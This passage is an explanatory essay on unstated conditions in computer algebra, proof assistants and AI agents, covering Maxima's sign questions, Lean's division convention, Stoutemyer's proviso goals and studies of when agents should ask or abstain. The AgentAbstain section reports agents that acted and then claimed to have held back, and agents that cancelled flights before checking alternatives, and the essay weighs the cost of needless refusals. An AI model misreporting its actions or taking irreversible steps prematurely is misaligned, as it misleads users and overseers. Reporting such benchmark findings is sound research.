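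*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) connects this weakness to AI safety. An "oracle AI" is a hypothetical, very capable system that only answers questions. Some researchers have proposed it as a safer alternative to AI systems that act on their own. Sarma and Hay regard computer algebra systems as primitive oracles for mathematics, which a more general AI might one day use as components.

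From that point of view, small errors matter more than they do to a student. Besides the integral of x^n, Sarma and Hay describe a system that gives x = 1 as the solution of an equation whose left side is undefined there. In an equation such as (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0, the simplifier reduces the left side to x − 1, and the solver then finds x = 1, where the original left side is 0/0. Each step is reasonable, but the simplifier doesn't pass on the condition x ≠ 1, which the solver needs. Sarma and Hay, like Sangwin, worry about errors that spread through later work, and they add that a superintelligent system could exploit them.

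They recommend joining computer algebra to proof assistants and describe the options as a trade-off between trust and labour. Building the algebra system inside the proof assistant, as Kaliszyk and Wiedijk did, makes its answers as reliable as the proof assistant, but someone would have to redo the hundreds of person-years of work that went into existing algebra systems. It takes less work to let the proof assistant call an ordinary algebra system and to mark the steps that depend on it as less certain.

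The superintelligence part of this argument is speculative, and Sarma and Hay offer no evidence that anyone has exploited an algebra error, but the case for checking is sound without that part. Their doubts about language-based question answering are now dated. They considered the systems of their day, such as IBM's Watson, too varied in design to analyse rigorously, but language models now write proofs that a proof assistant can check regardless of the model's design. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the startup Axiom pairs readable proofs with versions checked in the proof assistant Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI solved ten longstanding problems with its Astra model and released complete Lean proofs.

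A checked proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses, but not that those hypotheses match the question someone had in mind.

### Conventions inside proof checkers

A proof checker won't accept a step unless it has every hypothesis the step needs. Wiedijk's *Conditional Computing* illustrates this with a proof that the square root of a prime number p is irrational. One step concludes from √p = m/n that m·m = p·n². On paper, most people would multiply both sides by n and square them. In the proof checker Mizar, the step also needs the hypothesis that n is not zero. Another step, concluding that one number is larger than another, needs three hypotheses, and whoever writes the proof has to cite each by its label.

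Wiedijk finds such calculations tedious and would like computer algebra to do them, but he argues that the systems of the time had no general way to accept the conditions. When he later lists the calculations he wants automated, he acknowledges leaving out conditions such as "n is not zero" to keep the list readable.

Proof assistants have their own way of reducing the burden. In Lean, dividing any number by zero gives zero. A 2023 discussion in the Lean community (2023) mentions the standard example:

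(a + b)/c = a/c + b/c

In ordinary mathematics this requires c ≠ 0. In Lean it holds for every c, because both sides are zero when c is zero, so nobody has to state or prove the condition.

Lean's proofs are still valid because "/" stands for a slightly different operation, which agrees with ordinary division whenever the denominator isn't zero. In *Division and Mod by 0*, a forum thread about the proof assistant Rocq, one contributor argues that theorems using this kind of division are if anything stronger, since they also cover the zero case.

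Lean's convention that division by zero gives 0 does not remove every condition. The rule c/c = 1 still requires c ≠ 0, because 0/0 is 0. Wiedijk's step from √p = m/n to m·m = p·n² also needs a condition. If p = 0, m = 1 and n = 0, then √p and m/n are both 0 in Lean, but m·m is 1 and p·n² is 0. Lean would reject the step unless the author ruled this case out, for example by stating that p is positive.

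The proof assistant Agda instead requires a proof that the denominator isn't zero, though it tries to find one itself, according to a message quoted by Mario (2015) in the mailing-list post *618*. Another option is a logic in which statements can be undefined as well as true or false. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, rejects this option because it would mean giving up classical logic.

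Some mathematicians dislike Lean's choice to define division by zero as zero. One member of the Lean community (2026) protested that mathematicians talk about undefined quantities all the time. Hillel Wayne, who defends the convention as mathematically consistent, warns that what suits a theorem prover may not suit a programming language. If a program computes an average by dividing by the number of patients, a result of zero could hide that there were no patients.

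A Lean theorem stated without conditions can need one when someone reads it as a statement about ordinary division, so even users of software this strict have to know its conventions.

### Agents that should have stopped

An AI assistant withholds, or abstains, when it declines to answer or act because it doesn't know enough to decide what to do. In *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that current agents abstain too rarely. They describe a "compliance bias", a tendency to go ahead without the necessary information or permission, which they attribute to training and benchmarks that treat going ahead as correct.

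*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks, which they carry out with software tools in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is fully specified, and the agent should do it. The other differs in a single respect that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Random behaviour can't score above 25%.

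Language models generated the tasks, and three human reviewers judged between 94% and 98% of a sample to be well designed. Scoring for tasks that change something, such as sending an email, used both a record of the agent's actions and another model's reading of its final message.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the mean was 45.7%. On average, models responded correctly to 80.6% of the tasks they should do but only 59.1% of those they should not. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this test, so the scores are probably out of date. The imbalance may persist, because later versions in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at acting and worse at abstaining.

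In the published scores, the 17 models passed an average of 51% of pairs when a required detail was missing and 39% when the requested action was ambiguous. This is some evidence against the argument by Huang and colleagues that ambiguity is easier to notice than missing information. The scores don't settle the matter, because a model might notice an ambiguity and still pick one reading.

Liu and colleagues also sorted what agents did on the tasks that called for abstention:

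| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Held back without clearly saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The 17.8% most closely resemble the unchanged expression that Stoutemyer calls cruel. Nothing bad has happened, but the user doesn't learn what the agent needs. The outcome in the last row is rare but much worse. Liu and colleagues also describe agents that cancel a flight before checking whether another seat is available, then report that the rebooking failed. In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang similarly distinguish timely abstention from delayed abstention, in which an agent stops only after taking unnecessary steps.

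Agents didn't hold back more often when an action would change something, though one might hope they would. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved such actions and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

Liu and colleagues count refusing and asking equally as abstention, but they don't count acting with a hedge. An agent that acts on the most likely reading and tells the user what it assumed therefore fails the task. The test measures how well agents follow a policy of holding back, and doesn't measure how often a stated guess would have served the user just as well.

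### Answers for every reading, and what caution costs

An assistant can also list every case, but the number of cases grows quickly. If an answer about paracetamol depends on which of four age groups the patient is in, whether they have liver disease, and whether they have already taken some today, it has to cover 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases, and a worried parent has to find the right one.

The methods that shorten guarded expressions work here too. The assistant can delete impossible cases, such as those for adults when the user has mentioned a six-year-old. It can also merge cases that lead to the same advice. Someone who asks whether to take paracetamol before or after a meal doesn't need separate answers, since either is fine. Full coverage is a good choice when only two or three cases remain.

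A single statement that holds in every case is shorter than a separate answer for each case, but it may not be very informative. For example, water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure around it. This is true at any altitude, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what temperature to set a kettle to.

The downside of refusing is easiest to see when one reading is much more likely than the others. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the usual reading is right, and that refusing has no value either way. Answering is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good (0.95/0.05 = 19). The ratio of harm to good will be far lower than 19 for a pasta recipe, even if the user might be avoiding gluten, but it could easily be higher for a medicine dose.

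The AgentAbstain results allow a rough comparison of two real policies. Gemini 3 Flash correctly handled 91.7% of the tasks it should do and 43.6% of those it should abstain from, while Claude Opus 4.7 correctly handled 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus 4.7 is clearly better on the test's even mix of tasks. But if only five requests in 100 called for abstention, Gemini 3 Flash would fail on about eight ordinary requests and three risky ones, while Opus 4.7 would fail on about 22 ordinary requests and one risky one. Based on the unrounded figures, Opus 4.7 would fail on roughly eight more ordinary requests for each risky failure it avoided.

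This somewhat overstates how much caution hurts performance on ordinary tasks, because some failures on them are mistakes rather than needless refusals. It also treats every failure on a risky request as harmful, although some agents merely stopped without saying so. Still, the more cautious agent is better in this example only if a failure on a risky request is at least eight times as bad as a failure on an ordinary one. That may be true of an agent that cancels flights, but probably not of one that looks up train times.

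## The case for asking the user

A program that lacks a value can ask the user for it. Macsyma, an algebra system that MIT researchers began in the 1960s, interrupted its calculations to do this, and its successor Maxima still does. The user gets one answer, for the case they care about, instead of a long list of cases or an unsimplified expression.

### A question from Maxima

In an example from the Maxima documentation, a user wants the integral of cos(x)/(x² + a²) over the whole number line. The exchange goes like this:

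1. Maxima needs the sign of a, so it searches the facts that the user has already declared, for instance by typing assume(a > 0).
2. It finds nothing about a and prints "Is a positive, negative, or zero?"
3. The user types "positive".
4. Maxima records the reply, finishes the calculation and returns πe^(−a)/a.
5. It deletes the reply.

A user's answer to a question from Maxima lasts only for the current computation, according to the Maxima manual that Debian distributes. *Definitions for Simplification*, an older Maxima manual page that still uses Macsyma's name, gives the limit as one "C-line", meaning one numbered command. If the user types the same integral again, Maxima asks again, but a fact declared with `assume` stays until the user removes it.

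Maxima did not always delete the user's answer on time. In *asksign, clearsign, and meval\*, causes problems*, Kaiser (2009) entered the integral of x^n from 1 to infinity and, when prompted, answered that n was positive. That integral is infinite, so Maxima stopped with an error, which made it skip the deletion. It still treated n as positive in the next command. After an unrelated command such as 2+2, the answer was gone. Kaiser considered this a bug and proposed a fix.

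Maxima doesn't keep the user's reply, and its answer, πe^(−a)/a, doesn't state that a is positive. If the user later sets a to −1, the formula gives about −8.54 instead of the correct value of about 1.16. Maxima could have asked only whether a is zero, since πe^(−|a|)/|a| is correct for both positive and negative a. At a = 0, the integral is infinite.

Users can also find it hard to tell what a question is about. In the mailing-list thread *$asksign might need its own context* (2010), a Maxima developer imagines a command that adds two integrals, both containing a. If Maxima asks for the sign of a once, the user can't tell which integral prompted the question. If it asks twice, the user can't tell which question goes with which integral, because Maxima may have reordered the integrals. Remembering replies for longer would avoid the repetition, but Raymond Toy wrote in the same thread that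 he wasn't sure he wanted Maxima to assume that a = −1 "for ever after".

The assume_pos setting makes Maxima treat parameters as positive, which prevents some questions but not all. For example, the sign of log(a) depends on whether a is greater than 1, so Maxima still prompts the user for that information.

### Stoutemyer's defence and his objections

Stoutemyer calls leaving an expression unchanged cruel and asking the user "a more kindly route." For 1/√z − √(1/z), the program would ask whether z is negative, add the reply to the user's input as a condition, and return either 2/√z or 0. The user learns that the condition exists, and it stays on the screen, whereas a reply to Maxima does not.

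But Stoutemyer also has several objections to asking. A question may turn out to be irrelevant, because a program simplifies an expression piece by piece and may ask about a piece that it later multiplies by zero. He expects careful users to repeat the calculation with the opposite reply and be annoyed when nothing changes. Less careful users may wrongly conclude that the answer depends on their reply.

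An assistant can ask a needless question, such as which operating system someone uses, and then give instructions that work on all of them. When there are only a few likely replies, it can avoid this by drafting an answer for each and asking only if the drafts differ. An algebra program in the middle of a long calculation would have to finish the calculation for every case to make the same check, which is the work that asking was meant to avoid.

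Questions can also concern something the user has never heard of. Stoutemyer's *Computer algebra system and method*, a patent for Texas Instruments calculators, describes a program that solves differential equations. One method it tries, the Laplace transform, replaces the original variable with a new one, usually called s. The program may then ask for the sign of s, although the user never typed an s. Similarly, a coding agent might ask someone who reported a broken button how the program should manage its cache.

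A reply also covers only one case, so a user who wants every case has to repeat the calculation with each combination of replies. Three questions about signs can require up to 27 runs, and Stoutemyer notes that many of them may give the same result. This matters less for an assistant, since a parent who asks about paracetamol usually has one child of one age in mind, though it matters more if the user is a nurse writing a leaflet for all parents.

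Finally, there may be nobody to reply. Programs often run calculations in batches, and people leave long ones running overnight. If the program stops to ask a question in the first minute, it may do nothing more until morning. An AI agent has the same problem when it works unattended or takes its instructions from another program.

Maxima's developers argued about this because other software, such as the mathematics system Sage, uses Maxima as a calculating engine. Dodier wanted it to work without questions. Fateman (2009), in *sign of expression in integration*, replied that Maxima was designed to be interactive, and that if the information is missing a program has only six options. It can:

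- stop with an error
- stop and ask
- work out a tree of answers for every possible reply, which may never end
- give an incomplete answer
- give a clumsy or possibly wrong answer
- be too weak to reach the point where the question arises

He invited Dodier to add to the list. Another post, *Asksign quick and dirty*, proposes an option missing from it, answering under a stated assumption. Maxima would pick one of the possible replies itself and return that choice with the result: "the assumptions may be ridiculous, but at least they're documented". The post also suggests a mode for programs that can supply facts, in which Maxima would return a note such as "that depends on the sign of a" instead of asking a question. The other program could then state the sign and start again.

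Stoutemyer reaches a similar compromise. If nobody can reply, he would have the system assume the most likely case and add that condition to the input, where the user can see and edit it. If someone can reply, he would keep the option of asking, since it avoids cluttered lists of cases.

### Deciding which questions are worth asking

An assistant can't ask about every unstated condition, so it needs a way to choose. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) divided clarification into deciding when to ask, choosing the question and using the reply. They worked with GPT-3 and Llama 2, so their results are dated, but the problem they identified remains.

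A model's uncertainty is not enough reason to ask. It may be uncertain because it doesn't know a fact, in which case the user probably can't help, or because it doesn't know what the user means. Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, tries to measure only the uncertainty about meaning:

1. The model writes a clarifying question.
2. It then plays the part of the user and writes ten replies.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
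4. The method calculates the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all the replies agree and rises as they become more evenly split.

One request was to translate "There, on the trunk." The trunk was part of a car in 60% of the simulated replies and a storage chest in 40%, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. Another request was "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" For this one, 80% of the replies meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, an entropy of 0.72 bits. An assistant that could ask only one question should therefore ask about the trunk.

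Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM by letting it choose one input in ten for clarification. Across six combinations of model and task, its choices achieved between 6% and 24% of the improvement available from clarifying every input. Random choice would achieve 10%, so INTENT-SIM more than doubled that benefit at best and did worse than random in one case. Given one input where clarification would help and one where it wouldn't, it ranked them correctly between 50% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test was also generous, because a model that had seen the possible readings wrote the questions and replies.

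Their results also give some support to answering the usual case without asking, since asking helps less if most people mean the obvious thing. When every reading of a question counted equally, clarification raised GPT-3's score on factual questions from 22.7% to 40.8%. When readings were weighted by how often people meant them, clarification raised the score from 51.8% to 61.8%.

Entropy doesn't show how much a reply would change the answer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from a measure that does, the value of information:

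value of a question = (expected usefulness of the best answer after the reply) − (expected usefulness of the best answer now)

Suppose someone wants flights to Portland, with an 80% chance that they mean Portland, Oregon, and a 20% chance that they mean Portland, Maine. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, answering for Oregon is worth 0.8 on average. Asking "Which Portland?" first raises this to 1, so the question is worth 0.2. Asking for the passenger's middle name is worth nothing, however uncertain the assistant is about it, because the flights are the same whatever the name is. This is a precise form of Stoutemyer's objection to irrelevant questions.

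By this formula, no question has a negative value, since an assistant can always ignore the reply. A sensible policy therefore has to subtract something for the user's time and patience, then compare the result with the value of stating the assumption instead.

### Training a model to ask

An assistant rarely knows these probabilities, so Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to ask useful questions by trial and error. The task was to write descriptions for an image generator. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs and processed each one as follows:

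1. A language model splits the description into separate details, such as the colour of a car.
2. The procedure hides between 1 and 15 of them and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant asks one question for each hidden detail. It doesn't know how many there are, and the procedure stops it when it has used them up.
4. A simulated user, which has the full description, answers only what the assistant asks.
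5. The assistant writes its own full description, and another model checks how many of the hidden details it contains.

The assistant's reward is the share of hidden details it recovers. For each request, the assistant makes 32 attempts, and training reinforces the ones that beat the average. A detail that is easy to guess raises the score of nearly every attempt, and so raises the average too, which means training mostly rewards good questions.

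The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On 78 new descriptions, with a simulated user who answered every question, it recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% after. The training improved its questions but not its guesses, since it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after when it wasn't allowed to ask anything.

The training was less successful at teaching the model when to stop. When the trained assistants could decide whether to ask another question, they usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details. This is not surprising, since they had trained with a fixed number of questions. Practising with impatient simulated users, who could break off at any time, didn't help either. When tested with an impatient user and a fixed number of questions, a model trained this way recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for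 the model trained with patient users.

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant on 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the dialogue | 194.5 | 266.8 |
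| Duration in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in similarity between image and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner with the trained assistant, though they had more to read and write. The images were also closer to the photographs, but the difference was small on a similarity score with a maximum of 1, and the study didn't measure whether people preferred the results. It compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so a stronger model with a good prompt might do as well.

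The task also favours asking, because the participants had the photograph in front of them and could look up any detail. Someone who wants a birthday card, by contrast, often has no opinion on the colour of the balloons and would like the assistant to choose.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Software work is a harder test, because several pieces of information may be missing at once and the agent can find some of them itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real bug reports and feature requests with known solutions. GPT-4o shortened each one to a general description of the problem without the important details. Six models then tried to solve the tasks under three conditions: with the full report, the short version, or the short version plus a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

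Asking raised the success rates of all six models, by up to 74%. The table shows how close each model came to its success rate with the full reports.

| Model | Success with questions, as a share of success with the full report |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 | up to 80% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% |

In this experiment, the prompt said that details were missing and told the agents to ask for them. Without that instruction, they almost never asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which agents received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask. Even with a prompt that strongly encouraged questions, most of the models chose badly:

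| Model | Asked although the report was complete | Didn't ask although it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% |

Llama asked nearly every time and Qwen never did, so neither was responding to the report, though an agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed the gap. The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. With a neutral prompt, Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the incomplete reports. DeepSeek missed only 31% with the neutral prompt, but it missed more when encouraged to ask. All these models are old, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more ready to ask, which suggests that the habit has changed in at least some newer models.

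The agents also differed in what they asked. DeepSeek tended to ask about details of the code that the simulated user often didn't know, such as whether any existing tests showed the fault. Like the question about the sign of s, these were questions for the program's author. The two Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, such as an example of an input that failed. Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions per task as Qwen got from six.

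Qwen sometimes made poor use of the user's replies. When the user told it which files to change, it searched for them again, and it solved 52% of those tasks, compared with 55% of the tasks where it hadn't received the locations. Maxima once had a cruder version of this fault, which *Regression in integration* (Barton, 2013) discusses. When a user integrated c/x^n, Maxima asked whether n − 1 was zero. The user replied that it wasn't, but Maxima returned the logarithm, which is right only when n = 1.

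Asking didn't save the agents any work. Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't, and Qwen took about 65 either way. Silent assumptions also sometimes succeeded. One shortened report concerned how a program should interpret two-digit years, and Qwen recalled the relevant internet standards and correctly assumed what the user wanted without asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that Qwen may have seen some of these tasks in training.

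The benefit of asking is probably smaller in ordinary use. The shortened reports left out more than real vague reports do, especially error messages and code. The simulated user was also always available and never lost patience. It could name the files that needed changing, which many people who report bugs couldn't do.

### When people ask

People ask for clarification less often than one might expect, so they may not be the best model for an assistant to copy. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 recorded conversations between pairs of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't touch the blocks, and typed instructions for the other, the builder, to follow.

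Experts marked 40 places where a word such as "that" or "this" could refer to more than one thing. Only one was even loosely related to the subject of a later clarifying question. The ambiguity was often harmless. If the architect types "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know whether "that" is the last block or the whole tower.

In other cases, the builder guessed wrong. One architect asked for something on each side of "the previous one", and the builder chose the wrong block and had to redo the work. Another asked for "the same thing on the other side", which led to extensive corrections.

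The builders asked 182 clarifying questions, mostly about missing properties of the task, such as the colour of the blocks or which way a row should point. In this report's terms, they asked when an instruction was underspecified but rarely when it was ambiguous.

Madge and colleagues gave several language models the same conversations up to the points where a question might help. The models asked about ambiguous words more often than people did, and about missing details of the task less often. At the 16 places where a word could refer to more than one object or position, the human builders had asked nothing. Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question at five of these places, while the older Llama 2 asked none unless the prompt told it to reason step by step.

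These figures are weak evidence of what models do unprompted, because the instructions required the models to include a question if anything might be unclear. The numbers are also small, one person judged whether the questions were relevant, and nobody tested whether asking them would have led to better buildings.

Unlike the models, the builders also made a habit of checking that they had understood. They asked 218 questions to confirm this, many of them after they had already placed the blocks, such as "like that?" or "is this right?" The builder had acted on an assumption that the architect could then see and correct. In Minecraft this is usually quicker than asking first, since removing a block takes only a moment.

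## The case for answering with the condition attached

An assistant can act on the most likely reading and tell the user which one it chose, as the Minecraft builders did when they placed a block and then typed "like that?" For the integral of x^n, this means returning x^(n+1)/(n+1) along with the condition n ≠ −1. The user gets an answer immediately and, if n is −1, knows to ask for a different one. This avoids both waiting for the user's reply and listing many cases, but it only helps if the condition is right and the user can understand it.

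### From a note on request to a note on the answer

In *Well... it isn't quite that simple* (1992), the survey of algebra systems mentioned earlier, Robert Corless and David Jeffrey looked for something between a bare formula and a full list of cases. According to Dolzmann and Sturm, they suggested that a system should ignore exceptional cases but give the user its assumptions on request. This keeps the output short, but someone who has forgotten that n could be −1 has no reason to ask for them.

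When the condition is attached to the answer, users see it even if they didn't suspect there was one. *On Parametric Linear System Solving* (Corless, Giesbrecht and colleagues, 2025) calls this the simplest approach and cites a 1997 paper by Corless and Jeffrey for it. The system gives the generic answer and lists the expressions that must not be zero for it to hold.

Jeffrey and Corless's *Teaching Linear Algebra with and to Computers* describes some students at the University of Western Ontario who had no such proviso. They wanted the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are the numbers λ that make it singular (its rows are no longer independent) when subtracted from each diagonal entry. They typed in the matrix with λ already subtracted, which had the rows (1 − λ, 3) and (−2, 7 − λ), and told an algebra system to row-reduce it, hoping to see when it became singular. They got the identity matrix,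 which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so λ no longer appeared.

Row reduction divides rows by their leading entries and subtracts multiples of one row from another. Here one can divide the top row by 1 − λ and clear the entry below it, which leaves (λ² − 8λ + 13)/(1 − λ) in the bottom right corner. Dividing the bottom row by that gives 1, and λ disappears. This is fine unless λ² − 8λ + 13 is zero, which happens at 4 − √3 and 4 + √3, or about 2.27 and 5.73. Those two numbers are the eigenvalues. (Dividing by 1 − λ causes no real exception, because at λ = 1 one can swap the rows and still reach the identity matrix.)

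With a proviso, the students would have seen the identity matrix and the condition λ² − 8λ + 13 ≠ 0, which contains everything they wanted to know. Jeffrey and Corless also discuss another format for the result that keeps the factor row reduction discards. Like Kahan's constant, this format makes the proviso unnecessary, but textbooks and teachers would have to change how they present row reduction.

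### Stoutemyer's first four goals

Stoutemyer's ten commandments give much more detailed rules for attaching conditions. He admits that algebra systems follow them so little that "goals" is a more accurate word than "commandments".

The rules involve two sets of values. The problem domain contains the values that the user allows, or the program's default if the user hasn't restricted them. The domain of definition contains the values for which an expression has a meaning. In plain words, the first four goals are:

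1. The result equals the input for every value in both sets.
2. If a single formula can't achieve this, the system gives a result for each case or adds a condition to the input, preferably after asking the user.
3. If the result has a meaning where the input had none, the user can choose to see a condition that records the difference.
4. Conditions on the input carry over to the result, and substituting a value that breaks one gives "undefined".

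Goal 2 prevents a system from silently losing cases. For 1/√z − √(1/z), Stoutemyer recommends adding a condition to the input when nobody can reply. The assumption then becomes an explicit part of a slightly narrower question.

Goal 3 is the optional mode for teachers who, unlike Stoutemyer, object to simplifications such as x/x = 1. (He even proposes an arrow with a smiling face above it for them, to be read as "improves to".) With the notes switched on, z(z − π)/(z − π) becomes "z, for z ≠ π". But if the input is

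z(z − π)/(z − π) + 1/(z − π)

then the result z + 1/(z − π) needs no note, because it still has no value at π.

Stoutemyer defends goal 4 by arguing, in a version of Murphy's law, that someone will eventually apply any widely used result where it doesn't hold. His example is Cardano's formula for cubic equations, which isn't always correct when the coefficients are complex. Most publications don't mention this, and people, including Stoutemyer, have misused the formula.

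Under goal 4, the integral of x^n would keep its condition n ≠ −1 in later steps. If the user sets n = 2, the condition is true, so the system drops it and returns x³/3. If n = −1, the condition is false and the result is "undefined". If the user replaces n with m + 1, the condition becomes m ≠ −2 and stays attached. The system can't always simplify conditions perfectly, but it doesn't have to, because an answer with a clumsy condition is still correct. In a 2020 message, Daly planned similar results, such as "f(x) provided x>0", with conditions that later calculations could use.

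### Conditions that the result already shows

The calculator described in Stoutemyer's patent for Texas Instruments, based on a July 2000 application, displays a condition only if the result would otherwise seem to hold for values where the input is undefined. The patent limits these conditions because showing one with every result would soon fill the screen.

The expression x²/x equals x everywhere except at x = 0, where it is 0/0 and has no value. The simplified answer x doesn't show this exception, so the calculator displays "x | x ≠ 0", where the bar means "such that". The expression x/x² also has no value at 0, but it simplifies to 1/x, and the reader can see the exception from the denominator, so the calculator adds no note.

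The rule works the same way for square roots of real numbers, which exist only for x ≥ 0:

| Input | Result | Note |
|---|---|---|
| x²/x | x | x ≠ 0 |
| x/x² | 1/x | none |
| √x − √x | 0 | x ≥ 0 |
| √x + √x | 2√x | none |

Each rule that can hide an exception has a condition attached, so the calculator doesn't have to work out where every expression is defined. For √x − √x, one rule collects the terms into (1 − 1)√x. Another replaces zero times any expression with 0, provided that the expression has a value, which for √x means x ≥ 0.

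Longer expressions benefit more. One of the patent's examples is

√(x² + bx + c) + ln(sin x + y + e^x) + 0/x.

The expression has a real value only if x² + bx + c isn't negative, sin x + y + e^x is positive, and x isn't zero. Simplifying removes the last term, so the reader can no longer tell that x can't be zero. The square root and the logarithm remain, and the reader can still infer their usual restrictions. The calculator therefore shows only the condition x ≠ 0.

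A comment on Mathematica Stack Exchange's *How to get a universal answer using Integrate* (2018) describes what a hidden exception can do. A user spent hours on a homework problem that relied on the integral of cos x · sin² x · cos nx from 0 to 2π. Mathematica had returned 0 for positive whole numbers n, but the integral isn't always 0. It is π/4 for n = 1 and −π/4 for n = 3. Working it out for general n gives

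−2n sin(2πn)/((n² − 1)(n² − 9)).

The denominator shows both exceptions, but sin(2πn) is zero for every whole number n, so the expression seems to simplify to 0 and the denominator disappears. By Stoutemyer's rule, the answer should be 0 with the note "n ≠ 1, n ≠ 3". The same user still thought Mathematica's assumptions worked very well in most cases.

The display rule isn't enough by itself. It requires no note for x^(n+1)/(n+1) or for the usual solution for the driven spring, since their denominators show where they fail. But the spring's denominator doesn't show that the swings keep growing at resonance. Goal 2 is stricter here, because the original equation has a solution at ω = k that the formula leaves out.

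Careful wording can make a condition visible without a separate note. If someone asks how much to budget for food on a week's holiday, "£210" could be for one person or a whole family, but "£30 a day per person" shows how to adjust the figure. "London is five hours ahead of New York" sounds true all year, but it needs a note because it's wrong for a few weeks when the two cities change their clocks on different dates. An assistant can avoid the need for that note by giving the current times instead, as in "It's 3 pm in London and 10 am in New York right now."

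### Settings, declared domains and named readings

Mathematica lets users choose how much to see. Wolfram's *GenerateConditions* (1996), a reference page for an option that several commands share, lists five settings:

| Setting | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| All | Every possible answer, as a list of cases |
| Automatic | The answer, with a condition only if it isn't "generically satisfied" |
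| True | The answer with any condition it needs |
| False | The answer without conditions |
| None | The input unchanged, if the answer would need conditions |

These cover every position in the debate except asking the user. "False" leaves the condition unstated, "All" and "None" are the two ways to avoid ever being wrong, and "Automatic" and "True" attach conditions.

Like Solve, Integrate's Automatic setting leaves out conditions such as n ≠ −1, which hold for almost all values, but keeps those that exclude a large range. For example, the integral of e^(ax) from zero to infinity is −1/a if a is negative and infinite if a is positive. Wolfram's examples show that Integrate returns the condition with this integral, and they show how to turn the condition off. A user who does so and then sets a = 2 gets −1/2, although the area is infinite.

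Some Wolfram commands, such as FourierTransform, leave out conditions by default. Sum does too in an example from Wolfram's *When do I use GenerateConditions and Assumptions with Integrate or Sum?* It returns 1/(1 − x) for the sum 1 + x + x² + … and gives the condition |x| < 1 only if the user sets GenerateConditions to True. At x = 1 the formula divides by zero, so the user can see that something is wrong, but at x = 2 it gives −1 for the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + … without any error message. A user who has seen Integrate return conditions could easily think that a result from Sum without conditions holds for every x. Similarly, if an assistant flags assumptions only some of the time, users could think that an answer without a flag depends on no assumptions.

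Users who already know that |x| < 1 can enter it as an assumption to get a simpler result. Derive, an older algebra program that Stoutemyer helped to write, lets users declare a domain for each variable and treats undeclared variables as real numbers. According to its help text, the program applies a rule only if it can tell that the rule is valid for the declared domain. For instance, it simplifies sin(nπ) to 0 only if n is declared a whole number.

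These declarations don't restrict later substitutions. Users can still substitute a negative number for a variable they declared positive, but "at your own risk". Derive also simplifies x/x to 1 without a note. Derive, which Stoutemyer worked on, therefore doesn't fully meet goals 3 and 4.

MathLive, a current set of mathematical tools for web pages, takes a similar approach, according to its documentation. Some of its rules for a symbol s apply only if the real part of s is greater than 1, and the software doesn't use them unless the user has declared something that guarantees this. It can also make simple inferences, such as that a number greater than 1 is greater than 0.

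People can declare facts to an assistant too. If someone says at the start of a conversation that they're cooking for a person with coeliac disease, the assistant can apply this to every recipe without flagging it each time. But a default, such as Derive treating variables as real numbers, is still a silent assumption for users who never declare anything.

Wolfram|Alpha, a service that computes answers to questions typed in ordinary language, shows its interpretation of a query next to the result. In one example from Wolfram, the output for "mechanical work calculator" includes the line "Assuming collinear force and distance" and an option to use "force, distance and angle" instead. The user can therefore see the assumption and quickly change it. The assumption matters because work, the energy that a force transfers by moving something, depends on the force's direction. A force of 1 newton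 over 1 metre does 1 joule of work if it points in the direction of motion, but only half that if it pulls at 60 degrees to the motion, as a rope might on a sledge.

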